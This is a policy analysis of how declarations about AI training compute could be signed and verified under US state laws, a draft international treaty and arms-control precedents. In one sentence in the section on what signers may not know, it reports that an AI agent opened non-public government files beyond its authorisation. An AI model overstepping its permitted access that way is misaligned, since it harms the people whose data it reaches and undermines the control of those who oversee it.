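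The required statements contain little about training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, languages, intended uses and similar details, but not the amount of computation used in training.

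Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. They must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal a large model that a company has never released, if the company has assessed it.

In New York and Illinois, these large developers must also file a disclosure statement that gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that fails to correct false information in it can be fined $1,000 a day. Both laws let the regulator decide what else the statement must contain, so a regulator could perhaps add a question about past training without a new law.

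New York has opened a registration portal for the purpose, and on 17 November 2026 its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state-backed research centre will help review companies' safety frameworks. The centre may notice a poor framework, but a company hiding its only large model would not submit one.

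The laws differ more in how they deal with false statements:

| Law | Named person who must sign | Maximum fine for a false statement | Whistleblower protection | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, under a separate EU directive | No, but the Commission can evaluate models |
| California | None | $1 million per violation | Yes, for safety staff | No |
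| New York | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the act itself | No |
| Illinois | The lead auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, for safety staff | Every year from 2028 |

An amendment cut New York's planned fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, so a first fine of $1 million would add less than 1%. That would hardly deter a company that wanted to hide such a run, though the damage to its reputation might.

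It is also unclear whether the bans on false statements would cover a lie about training. In New York and Illinois, they apply to statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and whether a large developer follows its own framework. The statement "We have trained no model above 10²⁶ operations" is arguably not about any of these. A state could still fine a large developer that used the lie to avoid publishing required documents, but it would first have to discover the model.

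Illinois has the strongest check because it requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the company cannot make the fee depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results, and the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

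This is a real improvement on Form F, which nobody checks. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and does not have to account for the company's chip-hours. Only a company that accepts that it is a large frontier developer will hire an auditor, so a company that falsely claims to be below the threshold avoids the audit. The nuclear ban treaty has the same weakness.

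These laws do not cover governments. Illinois and New York define a "person" to include companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so a government laboratory that trained a large model would have nothing to file. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. A treaty between governments could not rely on company filings alone, because some of the training runs that most worry the parties might take place in state laboratories.

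The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than the state laws because it is voluntary. President Trump signed it with six technology companies, which agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. A company that broke the accord would face no penalty under it, but one that falsely claimed in public to be complying might still face legal action for deceiving customers or investors.

### What a signature adds

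None of these laws requires a company executive to sign a statement about what the company has trained. A useful precedent is American financial law, which since 2002 has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. The officer bears that penalty personally, unlike a fine on the company, which shareholders ultimately bear.

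Personal liability gives an executive a reason to ask questions before signing. The officers of a listed company must certify what they know and that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. Many companies therefore ask lower-level managers to sign for their own departments, which gives each a chance to object. Someone who certified an AI company's training would similarly need answers from the people who schedule jobs on the chips, pay the cloud bills and run any subsidiaries.

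Some companies may do part of this work anyway. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to record in a memorandum which models they have classified as frontier models and the assumptions behind their computing figures. The act does not require them to file it. If investigators later obtained the memorandum, it would be far more useful to them than a bare "no", because it would show what the company had counted and who had supplied the figures.

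A signed statement also gives employees a specific claim to contradict. An engineer who remembers a large training run in March may not know whether it broke any rule, but would notice the conflict after reading that the company trained nothing above the limit that year. This works only if employees can see the statement. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, the bureau would have kept the filings confidential, so an employee might never have learned that the company had sent an affirmation.

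Employees also need a safe way to report what they know. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended that the proposal include a voluntary way for company staff and third parties to report. Illinois lets employees report violations to the state and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. But its AI law protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who ran a hidden training job might not be covered and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

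The internal reporting channel required in Illinois may also make it harder for executives to claim ignorance. Companies must share reports made through it with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in a report. An executive who received a report of an undeclared training run and then signed a denial could not plausibly claim to have acted in good faith.

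### What the signer may not know

An executive can sign a false statement in good faith. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public Australian government files, but the company did not learn of it until August. An executive who certified in July that no OpenAI agent had opened such files would have been wrong without knowing it.

A company is less likely to overlook a $140 million training run, because someone has to approve the money and reserve the chips. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs a tenth as much, so senior executives at a large developer may not hear about every one. They could also be wrong about a model's total compute if several teams trained it in stages, or if the company bought a smaller developer whose old records were incomplete. Albania's false chemical weapons declaration probably came about in much the same way.

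The wording of the law determines who bears the risk of such mistakes. Signers who promise only that a statement is true "to the best of my knowledge" are safer when they ask fewer questions. If the law punishes every error, honest companies may hesitate to sign, and those that discover a mistake will be tempted to hide it. New York and Illinois exempt a statement from their bans if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who never consulted the people running the chips would struggle to meet that test. The EU's negligence standard also pushes companies to check.

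These standards encourage a careful search, but the search can cover only the records a company has kept. Illinois requires a large developer to keep each full audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years. Neither the Illinois act nor the New York act has a similar rule for the logs of training runs. A company could delete its logs in the ordinary course of business, and a new executive could then search everything left and sign a false denial in good faith.

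## Draft AI agreements and the checking of declared training

Existing laws give regulators few ways to check a developer's claim that it has trained nothing above a limit. An international limit on training would need such checks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose an agreement led by the United States and China and describe in detail how inspectors would check AI training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans because it could cause human extinction. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

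### Limits on training and a register of chips

The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The government reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model that has already had its main training | Forbidden |

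The ban's limit on training computation is strict by current standards, at a tenth of the amount for which the EU requires a notice and a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. They set it low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computation.

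For a training run in the reporting band, the treaty's technical body would receive the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and its staff could examine the training data under supervision. The developer could use only approved methods. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. It would also have to submit a register of their locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. The draft exempts smaller groups because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to do 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners could not destroy chips without oversight,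 which is a sensible rule given what happened in Iraq.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to find groups of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for the smallest groups. On their assumptions, 10,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in little more than a day, 1,000 in 12 days and 100 in 117 days. Inspectors who kept to this timetable would reach most groups at about the time those groups could first complete a forbidden run. That is reasonable for runs that start on the first day, but a run that started a month earlier might already be over.

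A government that discovers a run above the limits must report it, and halt it if it is still going. This could work well when a company has broken the rules without its government's knowledge, but a government that ordered the run would have little reason to report it. Baker and colleagues point out that a host government should normally notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so a failure to report may suggest that the government was involved.

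The draft also provides for challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, with access within 24 hours. However, each inspection needs the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, whereas the convention's inspections go ahead unless enough council members vote to stop them. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites, and the other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and on the inspectors already stationed at declared facilities.

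### Models that already exist

The draft does not require a party to declare past training runs or the models it already holds. Governments and companies could keep using models that exceeded the limit before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues reason that many of these models are already public and cannot be recalled, but that a treaty can still prevent large modifications. Any further training of an existing model would therefore come under the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the main limit. A further training run could use only about 2.5% as much computation.

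Entry into force thus works as a look-back date, although the draft does not use the term. A model above the limit is lawful only if it existed on that day. Suppose inspectors find an unreleased model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in the treaty's third year, and the developer says it trained the model before the treaty began. The inspectors cannot check this against a list, because nobody had to declare such models at the start. Questioning the model would not establish when it was trained, and the treaty's date, unlike the NPT's, does not depend on an event that outsiders could detect.

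The draft is also unclear about a training run that is still under way when the treaty takes effect. If the partly trained model counts as an existing model, the developer could use only another 10²³ FLOP on it. If it does not, the earlier computation may or may not count towards the main limit.

The duty to report a discovered run may not fill these gaps. Its wording has no time limit and covers finished runs as well as current ones. But the ban applies only to training after entry into force, so a government could reasonably argue that the duty doesn't cover earlier runs.

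An appendix on how governments might build up to the treaty contains the nearest thing to a declaration of models held. At an early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly reports on their "high-consequence AI systems", covering each system's purpose, abilities and hardware. Other countries could volunteer the number of large models they have. Scher and colleagues describe this path as hypothetical and do not recommend it as such. Even a short list exchanged before the treaty would help inspectors recognise an old model later, but a party could still leave a model off it.

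### How inspectors would test a workload declaration

For training after entry into force, the draft relies partly on workload declarations, which are operators' accounts of what computations their chips carried out. Baker and colleagues divide the checking of such accounts into four tasks. Inspectors must establish that:

- the declared work took place as described;
- it followed the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
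- no large data centre or dispersed collection of chips is missing from the declarations.

The first task tests whether the declaration is correct, and the last two test whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues warn that the system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will exploit the task where inspectors are least likely to catch it.

Inspectors first count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the register and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin this immediately if governments let them in. With future chips, inspectors might be able to confirm each chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers at known places, but only if nobody could extract the secret key that identifies the chip.

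The operator then records each job as the work proceeds. For a training run, the records would include the code, the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. The operator calculates a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short string of characters, and sends the hash to the inspectors without having to show them the contents. Changing one digit of the file would produce a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the operator later produces the file, the inspectors can recalculate the hash to check whether the file has changed since the operator first calculated it.

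Next, the inspectors choose stretches of training at random and have them rerun. If they pick the stretch between checkpoints 400 and 401, the operator supplies both checkpoints, with the code and data for that stretch, to a computer that both sides trust. The computer starts from checkpoint 400, repeats the training and compares the result with checkpoint 401. A close match is good evidence that the declared computation produced the recorded result. The match may not be exact, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

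Inspectors can check work for customers in a similar way, by giving the declared model the recorded questions and comparing its answers with the recorded ones. A limit on training requires this check too, because an operator hiding a training run would have to report the run's chip time as something else.

The number of reruns needed depends on how much chip time is falsely described. If that share is *s*, and the inspectors rerun *n* randomly chosen stretches, their chance of picking at least one false entry is:

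1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

For the 10,000-chip data centre in the earlier example, and for one ten times as large, this gives:

| Hidden run | Share of the year's chip time | Reruns for a 95% chance of picking a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips | 8% | 36 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 chips | 0.8% | 373 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP on 100,000 chips | 0.08% | about 3,700 |

These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false entry, but a real one might not. Sampling is attractive because it limits the work. If each of the 373 reruns covered ten minutes of work on all 10,000 chips, a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips could complete them in about 26 days. A low limit and a large data centre would make the reruns take much more computation.

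Reruns test what the operator has declared. To find omissions, inspectors compare the chip time used by the confirmed jobs with the chips' total capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification and conducting a focused investigation if some chip time remains unexplained. If doubts persist, inspectors could impose more intrusive checks on the site, and governments could demand a temporary shutdown or apply partial penalties.

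This gradual approach is especially important under the MIRI draft, which allows parties to use force as a last resort and presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors who treated every gap in the accounts as a hidden training run would repeat the mistake many governments made when they assumed that Iraq was hiding its missing anthrax.

### Where the method came from and how ready it is

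Hengrui Jia and colleagues developed an early version of the rerun in 2021, so that developers could prove in a dispute that they had trained a model themselves. Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea for arms control in his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* He proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a declared run and provide records good enough to rerun part of it.

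A snapshot that matched no declared run would show that a run had been left out, so Shavit's method tests whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. He also wanted governments to track chips from the factory, because inspectors cannot examine a chip they do not know about.

One weakness of the rerun is that somebody might fabricate records of training that never took place. Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud addressed this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which introduced the term "proof of training data". They proposed that the developer commit in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the training examples, and that the inspector check whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the examples the model had supposedly just seen.

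In experiments with fairly small language models, their tests caught every type of false record known from earlier research. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the tests would catch a government with years to prepare. Baker and colleagues still list detecting fabricated code and data as an unsolved problem.

Chips could also help verify their own work. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, and it can hold a secret key for signing messages. It could issue a hardware attestation, such as a signed message that it had produced a certain model from certain code and data. According to Baker and colleagues, a limited open-source version already exists. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of a related feature, Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other the data.

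The UK's AI Security Institute used Confidential Computing to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. Such a test can establish facts about a model that a company has agreed to submit, but not that the company has no other models.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand a determined government. They cite Intel's report of 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices would avoid some of these problems, but inspectors might need one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

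Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They were more hopeful about a secure processor fitted alongside a chip to check what the chip is doing. They thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then add it to chips already in use.

A year later, Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that chips secure enough to monitor remotely would take two to five years, though weaker versions could be ready within months. The estimate was more than a year old, but they knew of no significant progress since and thought it would still take two to five years. Until the secure chips were ready, their draft would rely on inspectors at data centres, and chips that nobody could monitor well enough would have to stay switched off.

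### The months before monitoring begins

Baker and colleagues recommend combining six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. They designed the layers for current and future work, and only some can reveal much about a run that finished before monitoring began:

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty | Value for an earlier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Current chips are probably not secure enough | None, unless the features were already recording |
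| Network taps | Devices log samples of the data passing between chips | The best versions require redesigned equipment | None |
| Sensors and reruns | Meters measure power use, and trusted chips repeat samples of the work | The measurements are imprecise | Reruns only, if the developer kept its files |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Good while staff remember |
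| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly | Good while staff remember |
| National intelligence | Governments gather their own information | Other governments may be unable to check it | Good if an agency was already watching |

The technical layers mostly depend on records that someone makes or seals before or during the run. A hash proves that a file existed by the day somebody deposited the hash, but not that the file is accurate or existed any earlier. If a developer seals its 2027 logs in 2028, inspectors can detect later changes but not changes made before the sealing. In South Africa, inspectors could date old operating logs from the paper and ink. A computer file offers no comparable evidence unless somebody sealed it at the time or an outsider kept a copy.

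Suppose governments add a declaration to the MIRI draft covering all training since 1 January 2027, and the treaty enters into force on 1 July 2028. The chip register would be due on 29 October 2028, almost 22 months after the start of the declared period. On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days of that period. To check for such a run, inspectors would have the signed declaration and whatever evidence had survived.

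An honest developer that had kept the code, data and checkpoints from its declared runs could still let inspectors rerun samples and confirm that the runs could have produced the recorded models. Inspectors would learn much less about what else the chips had been used for. The developer could also seal all its existing logs and models on the day the treaty took effect. This would stop it from changing its account later and help inspectors tell old models from new ones.

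Scher and colleagues also propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. These would put an upper bound on how much computing a developer could have done with openly bought chips. The bound is less reliable for a whole country, because the records may omit smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Under their assumptions, even 100,000 of these chips working together could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours.

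As with any finished run, people would probably be the best source of evidence. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a secret project could use a much smaller, carefully chosen group. Baker and colleagues add that projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes less effective.

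The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers by banning retaliation, canceling confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting, and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But it would protect only reports of treaty violations or of other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. An engineer who reported a training run from before the treaty could struggle to show that it was either.

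A required declaration about the past could help here, because the draft expressly protects people who report false declarations. If the company had denied the run in its declaration, the engineer would be reporting a violation that took place after entry into force.

Intelligence agencies could also supply some of the missing evidence, and Scher and colleagues urge them to start tracking large groups of chips before any treaty takes effect. An agency that had watched a data centre throughout 2027 might know things that inspectors could no longer discover. A recording of conversations about a forbidden training run would be much stronger evidence than records of power use, but the agency might refuse to reveal how it obtained the recording. Other parties would then struggle to check the evidence, as UNMOVIC did with reports of Iraqi weapons trucks because it could not question the original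 source.

### Assurance and secrecy

Daley argues that checks that provide more assurance also expose more secrets, and this is a serious obstacle in AI. To test a workload declaration fully, inspectors may need the model weights, the training data and the code, which are among a developer's most valuable possessions. A rival that obtained the weights could start using the model immediately. The locations of data centres are less sensitive. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, although this could have helped an attacker.

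The two versions of the MIRI draft handle this problem differently. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would pass everything it receives to the United States and China, which would each make their own assessment. The other version is on a website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under *Article IV* of that version, the treaty's agency would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation, and a run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. Under *Article VII*, the agency would rerun declared work at its own facility.

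The first arrangement should give the American and Chinese governments more assurance, because neither has to trust the agency's judgement. But companies in each country would have to accept that the other country's officials might see details of their work. The second arrangement would protect the companies better, as long as the agency kept its systems secure.

Baker and colleagues address the general problem with methods that let inspectors test information without seeing it. In a trusted cluster, the inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, so it knows they run the agreed test. The developer controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it, including data, staff and radio signals, so a whole model can be tested with only a result such as "pass" or "fail" coming out. Confidential Computing is meant to achieve the same result through chip design.

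If these methods worked as intended, each side could assure the other while revealing much less. But Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted equipment "a tall order", and each side could reasonably fear that the other had hidden something in it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple, open designs and each take some of the devices apart to check them. A "fail" would also need an explanation. Inspectors might have to read the code or question the engineers to find out whether it came from a hidden run or a faulty log, so an honest developer's secrets would be most at risk when it needed to clear its name.

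Military data centres are even harder to check. The MIRI draft lets the technical body use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues recognise that other parties may see this as unfair. It could also make checks weakest where a government could most easily keep a training run secret.

Most methods that protect secrets are of little use for runs before monitoring began, because they depend on records sealed at the time. Inspectors would have to rely more on interviews, in which an engineer might reveal more than the answer requires. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow list agreed in advance. The MIRI draft lets the researcher's home government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An official in the room could stop questions about trade secrets, but would probably make an engineer less willing to mention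 an undeclared run.

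## What the cases share, where they differ, and what an AI declaration would need

The declarations on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differ in what governments had to reveal and in what others could do if a declaration was false.

| Case | What the party declared | Date | Lasting traces | Inspection rights | Penalty for falsehood | What exposed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban treaty | Past and present possession | None for disclosure; 7 July 2017 for verification | Nuclear material, if there was a programme | IAEA safeguards of varying strength | None set | No known errors |
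| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons held, past plants and transfers | 1 January 1946 | Buildings, munitions, chemical residues | Declared sites, and any site on challenge | Loss of rights, including the vote | A chance find in Albania, new governments in Libya and Syria, samples in Syria |
| Form F on biological weapons | Past research programmes | 1 January 1946 | Few, unless the programme was large | None | None | Defectors, a new Russian government, a South African truth commission |
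| South Africa | Nuclear material | Start of its safeguards agreement | Uranium, waste, operating logs | Anywhere, by invitation | Report to the UN Security Council | No missing uranium found |
| North Korea | Nuclear material | Start of its safeguards agreement | Plutonium and waste | Declared sites; it refused a special inspection | Report to the UN Security Council | Laboratory analysis |
| Iraq | Banned weapons and programmes | None | Few, after secret destruction | Almost anywhere | Continued sanctions, later the threat of war | Inspectors' investigations and a defector |

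The last column can list only errors that somebody found, so the table cannot show how often false declarations succeed.

South Africa is the only case in which inspectors had both durable evidence and free access, and they could largely confirm its account of a weapons programme that was already over. In North Korea they had evidence but little access, so they could show that the declaration was false but not how much plutonium was missing. In Iraq they had access, but most of the evidence was gone. Unless it had kept good records, an AI developer that opened its data centres a year after a training run would be closer to Iraq's position, even if it had obeyed every rule.

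Harsher penalties did not consistently go with more honest declarations. Iraq faced the worst consequences and lied for years, while Russia admitted the Soviet germ weapons programme on a form that carried no penalty. Six cases with such different governments cannot prove much about penalties, but they suggest that a party that expects to be punished for its first lie has a reason to keep lying.

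Many of the errors came to light through people who had no stake in the original lie. Companies have such people too, because engineers change jobs, boards replace chief executives, and a new owner has little reason to protect the previous owner's false declaration.

### How far a signature lowers the odds

Suppose 10,000 developers must declare that they have not exceeded a training limit, and 500 of them (5%) have exceeded it. Of these cheats, 95% sign anyway, as do 99% of the honest developers. The other 1% of honest developers don't sign because their records are poor or their lawyers are nervous. The signers are then 475 cheats and 9,405 honest developers. The chance that a signer has cheated is 475 ÷ 9,880, or 4.8%, barely below the 5% before anyone signed.

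Now suppose that inspectors check everyone who signed, with a method that catches 60% of cheats and never accuses an honest developer. It catches 285 of the 475. For a developer that passes, the chance of cheating is 190 ÷ 9,595, or 2.0%. The general rule is:

odds of cheating afterwards = odds before × (share of cheats who give this result ÷ share of honest parties who do)

For the signature, the figure in brackets is 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or 0.96, so the odds barely change. For the clean check, it is 0.4.

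We can't expect a check with no false alarms, as the problem of unexplained chip-hours shows. If the method also accused 5% of honest signers, the chance that a signer who passed had cheated would be 2.1%, almost the same as with no false alarms. But inspectors would accuse about 470 honest developers along with the 285 cheats, so roughly three in five accusations would be wrong.

Whether 2% is low enough is a political judgement. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not seismologists' estimates.

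A signature tells the other parties more if cheats refuse to sign. The following figures keep the same 500 cheats and 9,500 honest developers:

| Cheats who sign | Honest developers who sign | Chance that a signer has cheated | Chance that a refuser has cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 4.8% | 21% |
| 50% | 99% | 2.6% | 72% |
| 50% | 80% | 3.2% | 12% |
| 10% | 99% | 0.5% | 83% |

If nine in ten cheats refused to sign, the signature alone would be more informative than the 60% check. As the third row shows, a refusal is very weak evidence of cheating if the declaration is drafted with wording so vague or penalties so frightening that a fifth of honest developers will not sign.

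Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate with verification could count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a procedural violation itself. The second option seems safer because four out of five refusers in the first row of the table are honest. A refusal should therefore lead to an inspection rather than a verdict.

Cheats will refuse to sign only if they expect to lose more by lying than by refusing. Suppose a false denial is worth $500 million to a company because it avoids an inspection that would stop a profitable product. If the lie has a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty must exceed $5 billion. If the chance is 60%, about $830 million is enough. The first fine in the American state laws, $1 million, is far below both figures, and the European maximum of 3% of turnover reaches $830 million only for a company with at least about $28 billion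 in turnover. Prison for the person who signs might deter more than a fine, since that person may gain only a little from the lie. With either penalty, better checks make the signature more credible because they raise the chance of exposure.

### Choosing the date

A declaration with a late look-back date leaves out whatever happened before it, which for AI could include every model that companies trained during the negotiations. With an early date, officials must answer for years when nobody had told them to keep records. The Chemical Weapons Convention had to make allowances for missing files from the 1950s and 1960s, whereas an AI company may delete its training logs within months.

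Announcing a date in advance also gives developers a reason to hurry. With six months' notice, a developer with 100,000 of the chips described earlier could do about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the deadline. A date that has already passed when governments first publish it removes this incentive, as the NPT's did.

A look-back date can require a company to disclose an earlier training run without making that run an offence, so the company risks punishment only if it lies. Punishing it for a run that was legal at the time would be unfair. For the nuclear ban treaty, Mukhatzhanova preferred a date tied to the negotiations, which would suit AI fairly well. Governments could order companies to preserve their logs from the day the talks opened. They would still have to keep the date secret beforehand, which is hard if the talks follow months of public diplomacy.

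Even a clear date can leave a large gap, as American officials discovered in 1990. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries signed it on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988, according to UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019).

The Soviet declaration included the SS-23, a mobile missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde, 1990), a critical statement by an American congressman, gives the declared total as 200 when the treaty was signed and 239 when it took effect. The Soviet Union destroyed all 239.

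In early 1990 the new reformist government of East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s as well. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. The Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia Confirms It May Possess Banned SS-23s* (1990) reported 72 in Czechoslovakia alone, but the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) gives 72 as the total for all three countries, with 24 in each. American satellites spotted some of the missiles only after East Germany had disclosed them.

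Moscow said that it had sold or given the missiles to its allies before it signed the treaty, so they were no longer Soviet missiles, and that their new owners had not joined the treaty. The Los Angeles Times reported that American officials thought this was probably accurate but still accused the Soviet Union of bad faith. In April, Soviet officials added that the people who transferred the missiles had not told the country's leaders. In the newspaper article *Three-Card Monte With Missiles*, Gaffney (1990), a former Pentagon official, treated this as an attempt to escape embarrassment and complained that Washington seemed ready to accept it.

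The two explanations are compatible, and neither is absurd. The historians Savranskaya and Blanton show that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in April 1987 to give up the SS-23 without consulting his military chiefs, who strongly opposed it. That October, a paper for a high-level Soviet meeting advised against telling the Americans that the missile could fly up to 600 km, when tests had gone only to 400 km. Officers might well have kept quiet about the transfers in such an atmosphere, though this is not evidence that they did.

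The timing also makes it very unlikely that the Soviet Union moved SS-23s into Eastern Europe to get ahead of the treaty. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that it moved them in 1984 and 1985. If that is right, the move came about two years before Gorbachev agreed to ban the missile. Moscow's silence about them in 1987 is harder to excuse, because it was then demanding that West Germany give up its own American-made Pershing missiles.

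The official American finding of September 1991 described an "undisclosed program of cooperation" and repeated the charge of bad faith. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes the finding and adds background from his time on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The finding identified one probable violation, which concerned the missiles' re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads. American negotiators had never asked about arrangements with allies, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershings, which the United States controlled jointly with West Germany.

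Moscow's legal defence depended on when it had transferred the missiles, and Hyde doubted that American intelligence could establish this, since it had not suspected that they were there. A question about past transfers, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would have helped more than a different date. The Soviet Union would have had to disclose the 72 missiles or make a false statement that its allies' records could later disprove. If an AI declaration lacked such a question, a company could give its largest model to a partner the day before the look-back date and truthfully declare that it held nothing.

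### A model declaration for AI training

The following draft is for a company. It assumes that governments opened negotiations on 1 January 2027 and chose that day as the look-back date.

1. Since 1 January 2027, the company and everyone it controls have not trained, or paid anyone else to train, an AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, except for the models in the annex.
2. Since that date they have not held, received or handed over the weights of any other model above this limit.
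3. The annex also lists the company's largest training run since that date, whatever its size, and every model with an estimated total above 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
4. The signers have questioned everyone who allocates the company's chips, approves its spending on computing or runs a subsidiary. The annex names these people.
5. The company will keep its training records for at least five years.
6. The company will correct any mistake it finds. It will face no penalty for an honest mistake that it reports within 180 days of signing and before anyone else raises it.
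7. The company will publish this declaration and will not punish anyone who reports in good faith that it is false.
8. Inspectors with credible evidence of an error may see the relevant records and sites, and question staff.

The chief executive and the head of computing both sign.

The first two points cover more than training because a company can get a large model in other ways. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it to another, which trains it further with the same amount. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although neither company used that much. The words "in total" must therefore include training by previous owners, and the buyer needs a reliable figure from the seller. The second point also needs an exception for models that anyone can download, or thousands of small companies and universities would have to list them.

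The threshold is a compromise, because a lower one would cover more models but make a denial much harder to test. On 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes up about 8% of a year's useful computing, which gives inspectors some chance of noticing that it is missing from the accounts. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes up only 0.8%.

Third, compute estimates can be wrong. European regulators accept a 30% margin of error. With that margin, a model estimated at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be over the limit, so an honest executive could not safely declare that it was under. If the reporting band starts at 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company lists the model with its estimate and lets inspectors look at the figures.

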